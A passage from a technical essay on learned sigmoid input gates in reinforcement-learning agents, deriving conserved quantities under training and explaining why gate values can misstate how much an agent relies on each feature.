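and θ₂ changes by −η × 0.5 × 0.25 × (−0.417), or about +0.052η. The gate opens. The model's predictions are too low because it has not yet learned the constant, and since D is never negative, a larger contribution from D raises them.

With η = 0.01, the gate rises for about 275 steps, to 0.511. By then w₀ accounts for most of the constant, and D's contribution increases the error on balance. The gate needs well over a thousand more steps to fall back to 0.5. Somebody who stopped training after 300 steps would see the distractor's gate above its starting value and might conclude that the model needed D.

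Subtracting 0.5 from D beforehand would remove the problem in this case, because a distractor that averages zero cannot stand in for a constant. In a real agent, a distractor could also stand in for other things the network has not yet learned, such as a slow trend in the rewards. An early rise in a gate curve is therefore weak evidence that the task requires the feature.

### A quantity that training conserves

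Without simulating the updates, we can calculate how far the distractor's gate eventually falls. The following calculation starts from Senapati and Hanna's equations, but they do not carry it out.

When the steps are very small, a feature's weight and gate parameter change at rates proportional to −gE and −w·g(1 − g)·E. Dividing the second by the first cancels both g and the error:

dθ/dw = w(1 − g).

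For a sigmoid, 1/(1 − g) = 1 + e^θ, so (1 + e^θ)dθ = w dw. Integrating both sides shows that

w²/2 − θ − e^θ

keeps its starting value throughout training.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) defines a conservation law as a function of the parameters that stays constant under such idealised training, whatever the data and the starting point. A function qualifies if its gradient is at right angles to the loss gradient of every possible example. The expression above meets this condition because the error cancels for each example separately. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) had already linked such laws to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's output the same. Here, halving the gate while doubling the weight is such a change.

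Under this law, each gate's value depends on the size of its weight. For a useful feature that starts with w = 0 and θ = 0, θ + e^θ = 1 + w²/2 throughout training, which ends when g·w = m. Solving the two equations gives a final gate of about 0.50 for m = 0.1, 0.63 for m = 1 and 0.85 for m = 3. All three features are fully relevant, and the model learns all three coefficients exactly. The gates differ because the coefficients differ, so a feature's units will also affect its gate.

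For a distractor that starts with a weight of 0.5 and a gate of 0.5, the conserved value is 0.125 − 0 − 1 = −0.875. Its weight ends at zero, so θ + e^θ = 0.875, which gives θ ≈ −0.064 and a gate of about 0.48. The early rise does not affect this endpoint, because the gate retraces its path when the weight comes back down.

Senapati and Hanna are therefore right about the direction, but under these idealised dynamics the gate stops well above zero. Even with a starting weight of 0.71, the edge of their range, the distractor's gate would end at about 0.47. The weight would have to start at about 2.8 for the gate to fall to 0.05. The final gate values of a distractor and a useful feature with m = 0.1 differ by only about 0.02.

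The weight reaches zero before the gate does largely because the gate is a sigmoid. For two parameters u and w that multiply each other, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the conserved quantity u² − w². An ordinary multiplier that started at 0.5, multiplying a weight that also started at 0.5, would therefore stay equal to the weight and reach zero with it. A sigmoid gate moves much less for the same change in the weight.

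A larger network can close its gates further. With many first-layer units, the same derivation holds if we replace w² with the sum of the squared weights leaving the feature. For 60 features and 256 units, with starting weights spread evenly between −1/√60 and 1/√60, that sum begins at about 1.4. If training reduced all of a distractor's weights to zero, its gate would end at about 0.40, which is lower than 0.48 but still far from closed. Some of Senapati and Hanna's deep agents did end with distractor gates near zero, so something outside the idealised dynamics must have closed them.

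### Changing targets

Unlike in the regression, the targets in reinforcement learning change during training, because the critic learns from its own changing estimates. The agent's behaviour also changes the data. One guess is that a distractor repeatedly becomes useful and then useless again, and its gate drops a little each time.

This cannot happen under small-step gradient descent. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) defines its conservation laws to hold for any data set, and the law for gates holds for each example separately, so replacing the targets halfway through training does not break it. A distractor's weight may grow and shrink many times, but whenever it returns to zero, its gate returns to 0.48. Moving targets can matter only indirectly, by keeping prediction errors large and so adding to the noise in the updates.

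### Gradient noise

In practice, conserved quantities drift because each update uses a small random batch and takes a step of finite size. Marcotte and colleagues show that, when gradients stay bounded, the average drift is at most proportional to the number of steps times the square of the step size. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, for 50 steps at several step sizes and found the predicted pattern. The drift over 50 steps is tiny, but with a million updates and a step size of 0.001, this product is 1, and the conservation law may no longer constrain the gate much.

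Noise also has a preferred direction. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a formula for how gradient noise moves a conserved quantity. If we apply it to a distractor whose weight is close to zero, θ falls at each update by about

η²s²g²(1 − g) / (6B),

where s is the standard deviation of the random noise in the targets and B is the batch size. Noise keeps knocking the weight away from zero. On either side of zero the distractor adds error, and the correction that brings the weight back also lowers the gate a little.

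This mechanism closes gates, but it can be very slow. With η = 0.01, s = 1 and one example per update, the gate would need about four million updates to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The number of updates grows in proportion to batch size. It shrinks when targets are noisier, to roughly 40,000 with s = 10. Critics in reinforcement learning often have large, persistent errors, so noise may well help close gates there. In Senapati and Hanna's regression, however, the target is an exact function of X, so once the model fits it, every example's error is zero and there is no noise.

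In Ziyin and colleagues' experiments on matrix factorisation, noisy gradient descent settled where their theory predicted, while gradient descent without noise, from the same starting point, ended an order of magnitude away. This result supports the general mechanism, but the problem they tested had no sigmoid gates.

### Adaptive optimisers

Most deep-learning code uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A gate that feeds a small weight has a small gradient, but Adam scales it up, so the gate can keep moving when plain gradient descent would barely move it.

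Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified Adam in which every parameter moves at the same speed and only the sign of its gradient matters. They find that |U| − |V| stays constant when U and V are single parameters multiplied together. By the same reasoning, |w| − θ stays constant for a gate with one weight behind it. The table compares the endpoints when every gate starts at 0.5.

| Feature | Starting weight | Final gate, plain gradient descent | Final gate, simplified Adam |
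|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, m = 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Useful, m = 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Useful, m = 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Distractor | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The gates separate much more clearly under the simplified Adam, even though the data and the final predictions are the same. Gate curves are therefore hard to compare between agents trained with different optimisers.

Finite step sizes can lower the distractor's gate further. Suppose the model has already learned the constant and w₂ is jumping back and forth across zero. On both sides of zero, shrinking D's contribution reduces the loss, so θ₂ falls by a full step at every update while w₂ gets no closer to zero. At a step size of 0.001, 3,000 such updates would take the gate from 0.5 to 0.05. The real Adam averages gradients over several steps, which would damp much of this jumping, so the gate would probably need more than 3,000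 updates to fall that far.

*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a more careful analysis. It considers a model that has already fitted its data but keeps moving among equally good solutions because of fresh noise in the targets. Ordinary noisy gradient descent drifts towards solutions where the sum of the loss's curvatures, one for each parameter, is small, while Adam drifts towards solutions where the sum of their square roots is small. A distractor with zero weight and gate g contributes g²/3 to the first sum and g/√3 to the second, so closing its gate reduces both. As the gate approaches zero, g² flattens out sooner than g, so Adam's pull on an almost closed gate should fade less.

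Li and colleagues tested the difference on a problem with 10,000 inputs, of which only 50 mattered. Adam recovered the right answer abruptly once it had about 420 training examples, while ordinary gradient descent improved more gradually as the examples increased. They stress that this advantage depends on each parameter affecting the loss largely independently of the others, and Adam did worse in a matrix-factorisation problem where the effects interacted. A distractor that can stand in for the constant also interacts with another parameter, so the result may carry over only partly to the regression above.

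### Weight decay and penalties

Weight decay, the steady shrinking of parameters, reopens closed sigmoid gates if it is applied to all parameters, because it pulls θ towards 0 and the gate towards 0.5. Decay has a different effect when the mask is an ordinary number, because it then pulls the mask itself towards 0. *Mask in the Mirror* (2024) cites a proof for this case, which shows that multiplying each weight by a mask and decaying both is equivalent to the lasso, a penalty that sets useless weights to exactly zero.

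Decay on the network's weights alone does not explain low gates on distractors either. It shrinks the distractor's weight without moving the gate, which then ends slightly above 0.48. Such decay could explain high gates on useful features, because there it favours a smaller weight behind a more open gate.

A penalty on the gate values themselves, like the one McKee used, pushes them down. Senapati and Hanna used no such penalty, so it cannot explain their results. Such a penalty also does not always separate useful features from useless ones. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a sigmoid gate on the internal variables of a model that predicts the effects of actions. The researchers added a sparsity penalty so that the gate would select the few variables that the model's action signal could change. Instead, training shrank all the gate values almost equally. The penalty allows this because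 the gate multiplies the action signal, which can grow to make up for a uniform reduction.

Noise and the optimiser, probably acting together, are therefore the most likely causes of near-zero gates in agents trained without a penalty. A researcher could test this by logging the sum of squared weights behind each gate and computing the conserved quantity at every checkpoint. If that quantity stays constant while a gate falls, the gate is only shrinking along with the weights. If it rises, noise or the optimiser has closed the gate further than the loss gradient alone would have. Training the same agent with plain gradient descent and with Adam would then help to separate the effect of noise from that of the optimiser.

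## What gate curves have looked like in experiments

The regression had one distractor, but in their main experiments Senapati and Hanna gave deep reinforcement-learning agents 40 distractors and plotted how the gates changed. They used 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent moves a simulated body by driving its joints. Two tasks use a two-legged walker, two use a one-legged hopper, two use a fish, and three use a finger that spins or turns an object. In the other three, a cheetah runs, a two-joint arm reaches for a target (reacher-hard), and a chain of six links swims (swimmer6).

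### Forty distractors

Twenty of the distractors were noise. The researchers drew a random offset for each one at the start of an experiment, and at every time step the distractor took a new random value near that offset. The other 20 followed from the agent's own actions:

d = Wa + b,

where a is the list of action values, and W and b hold random numbers that stay the same throughout training. On the two-joint arm, which takes two action values, all 20 are mixtures of the same two numbers. An agent that used them could spread this use over 20 gates, and no single curve would show much of it.

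Because of the offsets, the noise can act as a constant input, as the distractor did in the regression. Grooten and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they tested Automatic Noise Filtering on a simulated cheetah task in which 98 per cent of the features were noise. SAC agents using the method reached a return of about 9,250 when the noise had a mean of zero, 5,642 when the mean was 1 and 637 when it was 4.

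### Returns with and without gates

Senapati and Hanna trained agents with SAC, PPO and TD3 (an actor–critic method that, like SAC, learns from stored experience). They ran each setting 10 times, changing only the random seed. SAC and TD3 ran for one million steps and PPO for three million. For comparison, they also trained an ungated agent on all the features and an "oracle" agent on only the task's own features, without the distractors.

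To average over tasks, the researchers rescaled each task's returns so that the lowest return of any agent became 0 and the highest became 1. Ungated agents did worse than the oracle under all three algorithms, and adding gates closed much of the gap.

For SAC and TD3, slow learning may not explain all of that gap. After every training episode, the researchers tested the agent on 50 episodes with newly drawn offsets and a new W. An agent that relied on the training distractors would score badly in these tests even if it did well in training. The gated agents' good scores are therefore some evidence that they did not rely heavily on the distractors as a group, though they don't show whether the agents relied on any single feature. PPO's scores don't provide this evidence because they came from the training episodes.

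Higher returns also do not prove that the gates had separated the features. Grooten and colleagues tested a version of Automatic Noise Filtering whose random connections never changed, so it could not learn to favour useful features. On a simulated humanoid task where 90 per cent of the features were noise, it still beat an ordinary TD3 agent, apparently because it had fewer connections to the noise. The full method did better still. Half-open gates could likewise raise an agent's returns before they have selected any features.

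Senapati and Hanna also compared their gates with two more complicated methods. One of them, MaDi, the conditional mask for images, did about as well as fixed gates with TD3 and worse with SAC. They suggest that a mask computed from each observation can overfit to peculiarities of the training data. The new distractors in the tests would also have been inputs to MaDi's mask network. But MaDi was at a disadvantage, since its gains on images came largely from blending in photographs.

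The other method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), comes from *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). CBM trains models of the reward and of how features influence one another, then uses statistical tests to decide which features to keep. It came close to the gated agents with SAC on the cheetah and walker, which its creators had also used, but its average over all 12 tasks was well below theirs.

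### Curves on three tasks

Senapati and Hanna discuss the gate curves for three tasks in detail. On reacher-hard with SAC, all but two of the gates settled close to 0 or 1, clearly separating the task's own features from the distractors. On swimmer6 with SAC, the gates stayed at intermediate values with no clear gap between the two groups, although the task's features still ranked above the distractors. On hopper-stand, SAC separated the features more sharply than PPO, whose gates remained diffuse.

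The SAC agent's gates may have differed from the PPO agent's on hopper-stand because they received more updates. SAC usually updates its networks at every step from stored experience, whereas PPO makes a few passes over each batch and discards it. The two agents' networks also used different activation functions, so the difference need not mean that the SAC agent used its observations more selectively.

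Each of these curves is an average over 10 seeds. Gate values stay between 0 and 1, so an average near either end means that the seeds gave similar results. If the average is 0.95, none of the 10 gates can be below 0.5. But an average of 0.5 could come from 10 half-open gates or from five open gates and five closed ones. If half the thermostat agents learned to use thermometer A and the other half thermometer B, both average curves would be near 0.5, even though each agent used only one thermometer. The swimmer's diffuse curves could be averages of 10 sharp but different masks, and the arm's two unsettled gates could belong to features that only some agents used.

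Averaging over seeds can also make a ranking look more dependable than it is for a single agent. Suppose a useful feature's gate averages 0.55 and a distractor's 0.45, and each varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the variation is independent and roughly bell-shaped, the average over 10 seeds puts the two in the wrong order about 7 per cent of the time. An engineer with only one agent to inspect would see the wrong order about a third of the time.

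Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that the gates are right. In the EEG model of Deshmukh and colleagues, the gates ranked features consistently across seeds, but the feature whose removal reduced performance the most had the lowest gate value.

### Sharp gates and good performance

Senapati and Hanna observe that sharper gates went with better performance. Their SAC agents did well on reacher-hard, where the mask was almost binary, and relatively poorly on swimmer6, where it was diffuse.

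Sharp gates may help an agent learn by blocking distractors. Poor learning could also keep gates diffuse, because an agent that has not yet worked out a task gives its gates weak and inconsistent gradients, which leave them near their starting values. In that case, diffuse curves would mean that the agent had learned little, not that it relied on every feature to some degree. The tasks also differ in how many joints the agent has to coordinate, which could affect both the gates and the returns. Comparing seeds within one task would remove that difference. If the runs with sharper gates also learned faster, and the gates sharpened before the returns rose, the explanation that sharp gates help learning would be more convincing.

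Clearer masks do not always come with higher scores. In the MaDi experiments, Grooten and colleagues trained a real robot arm to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. They augmented the images either by blending in photographs or by applying a random filter. The random filter gave arguably clearer masks but slightly lower scores.

A mask's design can also force it to be sharp. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) trained robot arms to imitate demonstrations, such as picking up a green block while ignoring four blocks of other colours. Its mask is a fixed table of weights, in which each row mixes the features into one input for the policy. The weights in each row add up to 1, so a feature can gain weight only if others lose it. Most rows ended up with nearly all their weight on features that mattered to the task. A weight of 0.9 in one of these rows leaves only 0.1 for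 all the other features. Sigmoid gates have no fixed total and can all open at once, so a gate of 0.9 implies nothing about the other features.

### When the actor and critic share gates

Training one shared set of gates on both losses brought returns close to zero. Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients, citing a 2025 finding by Samuel Garcin and colleagues that actors and critics tend to learn representations suited to different purposes.

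The earlier paper *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) also found that the actor and critic generally respond most strongly to very different parts of the screen, as measured by saliency. In Breakout, the actor's saliency came to centre on the ball and paddle, while the critic's appeared in the upper left corner, where the agent could tunnel through the bricks and score many points.

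The actor's and critic's losses can conflict severely over a gate even if both networks need mostly the same features, as Senapati and Hanna suggest they do in these tasks. This is because the gradient on a gate depends on the weights each network applies to the gated feature. Suppose the actor's weights on a thermometer are still too small and the critic's are too large. The actor's loss then pushes the gate up and the critic's loss pushes it down, although both networks need the thermometer.

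This disagreement could keep a gate from settling, but it doesn't obviously explain returns near zero. Another possible explanation is that SAC trains the actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so the actor's loss falls whenever the critic's estimate rises. If the critic's inputs pass through the same gates during this calculation, training can lower the actor's loss by changing the gates to raise the critic's estimates, without improving any action. The critic's loss then has to undo the change. When only the actor's loss trains the gates, stop_gradient blocks this route. Senapati and Hanna do not test this explanation, but a researcher could test it by blocking the same route while still training the gates with both losses.

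Senapati and Hanna compare the returns of agents with separate actor and critic gates to those of the other versions. Comparing the actor's and critic's gate curves would show more directly whether the two networks kept the same features.

### A small problem with known answers

Returns measure how well an agent acts, but not how accurately it estimates the value of its actions. To measure that accuracy, Senapati and Hanna built an environment with two actions, where the only useful feature was a position on a line. Randomly generated functions determined where each action led. They divided the line into 20 states and calculated the true Q-value of each action in each state, which is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

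They then added 10 noise distractors and 10 that depended on the actions, and trained small networks for 2,000 episodes to estimate the Q-values. Over 20 seeds, the gated networks had significantly smaller errors than the ungated ones in most of the 20 states. With two actions per state, there were 40 comparisons. About two would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. Gates can therefore improve the estimates a critic needs. The same environment would also suit a test of the gates, because only one of the 21 features is useful.

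This is also the test problem in which high temperatures produced confident but wrong masks. The equations of the earlier regression suggest how a useful feature can end up with a closed gate. If the feature's true coefficient is 1 but its weight starts at −0.5, its gate falls until the weight crosses zero. With a step size of 0.01 and a temperature of 1, this takes about 90 steps, and the gate falls only from 0.5 to 0.48.

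At a temperature of 10, the gate has dropped below 0.03 by the time the weight reaches −0.4. With the gate nearly closed, the weight changes so slowly that it takes more than a million steps to reach zero. Until then, the curve shows a closed gate on a feature that the task requires. A large network has many weights of mixed sign behind each gate, so this problem should usually be less severe there. Even so, a gate curve can look conclusive because the gate moved too fast at the start of training.

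### Checking a gate against behaviour

Senapati and Hanna offer gates as a simple way to help agents learn, not to measure how much agents rely on each feature. They judge the curves by whether the task's own features rank above the distractors they added. This is a reasonable test of filtering, but it does not show that an agent relies more on a feature with a gate of 0.8 than on one with a gate of 0.6. To show that, they would have had to measure how much the trained agents' return depends on individual features.

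*ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a different sort of gate. The agents walk through mazes where they must remember a cue and sometimes reverse it when they cross a symbol. The gate mixes information retrieved from memory with the network's current internal state. It changes at every step of an episode, so its plots do not show how it changes over training.

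The researchers froze the trained weights and replaced the gate with constants. Setting it to 0, which cut off the retrieved information, lowered the success rate by 0.24 in mazes longer than those used in training, and by 0.17 and 0.28 in two kinds of maze with symbols. Setting it to 1, which left only the retrieved information, gave a success rate of at most 0.26. In one of the mazes, the average gate value changed by only 0.03 when the agent crossed a reversing symbol. Someone looking only at that change could easily have underestimated how much the agent needed its memory.

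### Related curves from other agents

Few reinforcement-learning papers plot a learned input weight for each feature over training. Automatic Noise Filtering comes closest, because its connection counts can rise and fall as gates do. Grooten and colleagues tested it with TD3 on a simulated cheetah with 17 real features and 153 noise features. It reached an average return of 11,086 over five seeds, compared with 9,453 for ordinary TD3.

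The average counts separated the two groups, but in the actor, some of the 17 real features ended with fewer connections than they started with, much like the noise. Grooten and colleagues conclude that these features were redundant. This complicates Senapati and Hanna's standard, which treats every original feature as relevant, because a low gate on an original feature may be correct if the agent can get the same information elsewhere.

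Conversely, a gate can be open on a feature that the task does not strictly require. Xu and colleagues gave some agents only the smallest sufficient set of readings. Averaged over 18 artificial environments, these agents did worse in three of four settings than agents that received all recent readings.

The best agents always received the smallest set of readings and could learn which others to keep. The researchers suggest that redundant readings help a network estimate values from limited data. A gate may therefore stay open because its feature makes learning easier, even though a perfect agent could act just as well without that feature.

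## Why the size of a gate and reliance can come apart

Reading a gate of 0.9 as heavy reliance and a gate of 0.2 as light reliance requires four premises:

1. The weights behind a gate do not undo its scaling, so the gate controls how much influence the feature has.
2. The gates of different features share a common scale.
3. A single number can describe how an agent uses a feature.
4. When the agent's use of a feature changes, the gate changes at about the same time.

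Each of them can fail in an agent that has trained normally. A few lines of code fix some of these failures, but others would affect any method that scores each feature with a single number.

### Rescaling

Unit j in the network's first layer computes

hⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ gᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ),

where φ is the activation function and bⱼ is a constant. If we halve the gate of feature i and double every weight that leaves it, the feature's contribution to each unit stays the same:

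(2wⱼᵢ) · (gᵢ/2) · xᵢ = wⱼᵢ gᵢ xᵢ.

Every later activation is also unchanged, so the agent takes the same actions on every possible observation, including scrambled ones. Its policy use, return dependence and encoding of the feature all stay the same while the gate drops from, say, 0.9 to 0.45. We can set the gate to any other value g′ between 0 and 1 in the same way, by multiplying the weights by gᵢ/g′. An agent's behaviour is therefore compatible with every gate value except exactly 0, which a sigmoid never reaches.

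*Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) describes two similar ambiguities in networks without gates: swapping two hidden units, and flipping the sign of all the weights around a unit. Neither changes the size of any weight. Adding a gate creates an ambiguity that does affect the size of the gate, which is the number a researcher wants to read. Deshmukh and colleagues also mention this risk for their EEG gates.

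Under small-step gradient descent, a gate's value is not arbitrary, because the conserved quantity ties it to the weights behind the gate. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. If two features have the same units and starting values, the one with the larger gate also has the larger combined weight. But this link depends on the starting weights and the optimiser, which have nothing to do with what the finished agent does.

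### Units

In the regression with target Y = mX, a feature whose weight started at zero and whose gate started at 0.5 ended with a gate of 0.63 for m = 1 and 0.85 for m = 3. Both values solve a single equation, which combines the conserved quantity with the final condition g·w = m:

ln(g/(1 − g)) + g/(1 − g) = 1 + m²/(2g²).

Both sides are about 2.25 for m = 1 and 7.27 for m = 3. Suppose a technician changes the thermometer to report in units of three degrees. Every reading is a third of what it was, so the model needs a coefficient of 3 to make the same predictions. The thermometer's gate therefore ends at 0.85 instead of 0.63, even though the model's predictions and the information in the reading haven't changed.

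Units also affect how quickly a gate grows. With a step size of 0.01, the gate on the original reading passes 0.6 after about 470 steps. The gate on the rescaled reading takes about 870 steps to pass 0.6, because smaller readings produce smaller gradients, but it then continues to 0.85. Comparing the two gates at step 500 would give the opposite ranking from comparing them at the end.

### Duplicates

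If the model receives two identical copies of X, and both start with the same weight and gate, each copy ends up supplying half the coefficient. Setting m = 0.5 in the equation gives g ≈ 0.55. Adding a second thermometer therefore lowers the first one's gate from 0.63 to 0.55, although the model uses the temperature as much as before.

In practice, the copies rarely start equal. If one copy's weight starts at 0.5 and the other's at −0.5, the same equations give final gates of about 0.60 and 0.49, and the first copy supplies about 84 per cent of the coefficient. The second copy carries the same information as the first, but its gate ends close to the distractor's final gate of 0.48.

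The choice between correlated features remains arbitrary even with a penalty on the gates. Zou and Tian (2026) note in *GRIP2* that when several such features explain the data equally well, the strength of the penalty determines which of them a network selects. A low gate may therefore correctly show that this agent makes little use of thermometer B, but it is poor evidence that B is uninformative.

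### Rare states and combinations

Suppose the thermostat has a wind sensor that reads zero except during storms, which occur in one minute out of 1,000. During a storm, the sensor's readings vary as much as X does in the regression, and the target depends on them just as strongly. The average update to the sensor's gate is then 1,000 times smaller, so the gate needs about 470,000 steps to pass 0.6 instead of 470. The agent may lose a great deal of return if it mishandles a storm, but the gate stays close to its initial value for most of training.

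Dividing the sensor's readings by their standard deviation speeds up learning, but it also makes the readings about 32 times larger, so the coefficient falls to about 0.03 and the gate ends at 0.50. The gate then reflects the sensor's tiny average contribution over all minutes, even though the return an agent would lose without the sensor depends on what happens during the storms.

Other features matter only in combination. *LassoNet* (Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods that score features one at a time generally miss those that act mainly through interactions. Gates train together, so they can in principle detect such features. For example, suppose a model predicts v·(g₁x₁)·(g₂x₂) and the target is x₁x₂. If v starts close to zero and both gates start at 0.5, both gates end at about 0.70, although neither feature predicts anything by itself.

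When the answer depends on the product of two features, x₁ and x₂, the update to each gate includes the other gate's value as a factor. If the gate on x₂ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, the gate on x₁ receives a tenth of the update for the same error. A researcher who sees both gates barely changing might discard both features, though together they determine the answer. An ordinary network must also first learn to compute the product with its hidden units, and until it does, training does little to open the gates.

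### Masks that encode the answer

The pattern of a conditional mask can itself carry information, as when brightness changed the mask on thermometer A. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied systems where a selector network chooses a few features of each example and a predictor network answers from them. Training the two together rewards accurate answers from few features.

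One such system, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image. No pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector received the whole image, in effect classified it, and chose a pixel whose position stood for the digit, and the predictor had learned to infer the digit from that position.

To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden, so that the pattern of hidden pixels carried no information about the digit. EVAL-X identified the digit correctly from L2X's selected pixels 11.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Retraining a predictor on L2X's masked images would not have exposed the code, because the new predictor could have learned it too.

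This behaviour follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one per example. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum:

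| First feature | Second feature | What the mask shows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each masked input occurs in only one row, so a predictor can recover both features and their sum from it, even though the mask never shows more than one feature. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a mask avoids leaking information this way only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the features it selects. A fixed mask always meets this condition.

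A conditional mask can also omit a feature that matters in every case. In another experiment by Jethani and colleagues, the sign of one feature determined which group of other features produced the answer. Jointly trained selectors picked this deciding feature in only 24 to 62 per cent of examples, because the choice of group already revealed the feature's sign. When the researchers trained the predictor on random masks, the selector picked the deciding feature every time. EVAL-X reached 86.7 per cent on the digits with the selections from this method, REAL-X.

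None of these systems were reinforcement-learning agents, but a thermostat's mask network could do the same. If the outdoor temperature matters only when the window is open, the mask can let that reading through only then and always block the window sensor. The mask pattern would then indicate to the actor that the window was open. Three mask patterns would also be enough to signal whether to run the left heater, the right heater or neither. The incentive to encode information in the mask is strongest when training penalizes large masks. MaDi has no such penalty, so the incentive is weaker there.

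### Reading changes over time

Even if a gate's final value is meaningful, the shape of its curve during training may be misleading, because the agent's behaviour changes the data that trains its gates. Early in training, the thermostat lets the room temperature swing widely, and thermometer A's deviations from 20 might have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Once the agent controls the temperature well, the standard deviation might fall to 0.5. In the regression, the average gate update is proportional to the average squared reading, so the same mismatch between the model and the target now moves the gate a hundred times more slowly. The curve flattens because the room is steadier, even though the agent may still be changing how it uses the thermometer.

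The 20 action-driven distractors that Senapati and Hanna added have a similar effect. They vary widely while the agent explores and less once it settles on a narrow set of actions. If those actions have a nonzero average, the distractors can also begin to act as constants. Their gates may therefore change because the policy has changed, even though the distractors are no more useful than before.

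*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) shows that such correlations can cause large errors in other methods of selecting features. In one experiment, a hidden variable influenced both the agent's actions and 12 distractors. A method based on the statistical dependence between features and actions wrongly selected an average of 8.5 of the 12. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a method selects exactly the right features, fell to 0.403. A second method randomised the actions, which removed the hidden variable's influence on them, and its score stayed above 0.93. This method was designed to find the features an agent can control, which are not necessarily the ones it needs, and the experiment did not test gates. But gates, like the method that failed, learn from data generated by the agent's own choice of actions.

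Gates near 0 or 1 are also slow to reflect changes in reliance. Suppose a feature with a gate of 0.98 becomes useless, and the optimiser moves every parameter by 0.001 per update, roughly as Adam does when successive gradients agree. A first-layer weight of 0.1 then reaches zero in 100 updates. By then the agent may have stopped using the feature, but the gate has fallen only to 0.978. The gate takes about 1,700 updates from the start to reach 0.9 and another 2,200 to reach 0.5. Plotting θ as well as the gate value would show the decline from the start, although θ would still lag behind the weights.

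Averaging over seeds can hide when and how abruptly each agent's gate changes. For example, ten agents' gates for one feature might each jump from 0.1 to 0.9, the first at step 100,000, the second at step 200,000, and so on up to a million. Each jump raises the average by 0.08. With a little smoothing, the average climbs steadily for most of training, so reliance seems to build up gradually even though each agent's gate jumped all at once.

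### Remedies

The simplest repair for rescaling is to report the gate multiplied by the size of the weights behind it:

rᵢ = gᵢ · ‖wᵢ‖,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights leaving feature i. Halving the gate and doubling the weights leaves rᵢ unchanged. To remove the effect of units as well, a researcher can multiply rᵢ by the feature's standard deviation, or standardise the features before training. In the regression, this gives the following results.

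| Feature | Final gate | Gate × weight | Gate × weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, m = 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Same feature divided by three | 0.85 | 3 | 1 |
| Each of two equal copies | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useful, m = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wind sensor, after long training | 0.63 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Distractor | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The product clearly separates the weak but useful feature from the distractor, whereas the gates barely separate them. It still splits credit between copies, and including the standard deviation makes the wind sensor look unimportant.

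Many reinforcement-learning programs standardise observations using a mean and standard deviation that they keep updating as new observations arrive. As the thermostat steadies the room's temperature, the standard deviation of the thermometer's readings falls. The same change in temperature then produces a larger input, so the network has to shrink its gate or weights to behave as before. Fixing the mean and standard deviation after an initial period avoids this.

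A deep network can also shrink its first-layer weights and enlarge later ones without changing its output, as Zou and Tian observe. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore multiplies the weight matrices of all the layers together, to account for every path from a feature to the output. But this product ignores the activation functions, so paths with opposite signs can cancel. For example, a network can compute the distance between the room's temperature and 20 °C with two units, one active above 20 °C and one active below it. Their first-layer weights are 1 and −1, and both output weights are 1, so the products sum to zero even though the output depends entirely on the temperature.

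Size is also an imperfect guide to reliance. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) questions the common assumption that small parts of a network are uninformative. Its method instead trains some channels to give constant output, then removes them. Similarly, a feature with large weights can feed units that always give the same output.

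A penalty can make the gate value more meaningful only if it also covers the weights. The gates in *Dueling World Models* shrank almost uniformly because the network could compensate for smaller gates elsewhere. Penalizing the number of open gates instead did not help, as the gates collapsed at every penalty strength tested.

Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, analyse a penalty on the squares of both the gate and the weights, using a gate that can take any value. In the version with one gate per feature, they prove that wherever training comes to rest, the gate and the weights are the same size:

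g² = ‖w‖² = size of the combined weight g·w.

A penalised gate's magnitude ends at the square root of the magnitude of the feature's combined weight, whatever the gate's starting value. If two features have combined weights of 1 and 0.1, their gates have magnitudes of 1 and about 0.32. For a useless feature, both the gate and the weights go to zero. The penalty also slightly shrinks the combined weights of useful features and can reduce very small ones to zero.

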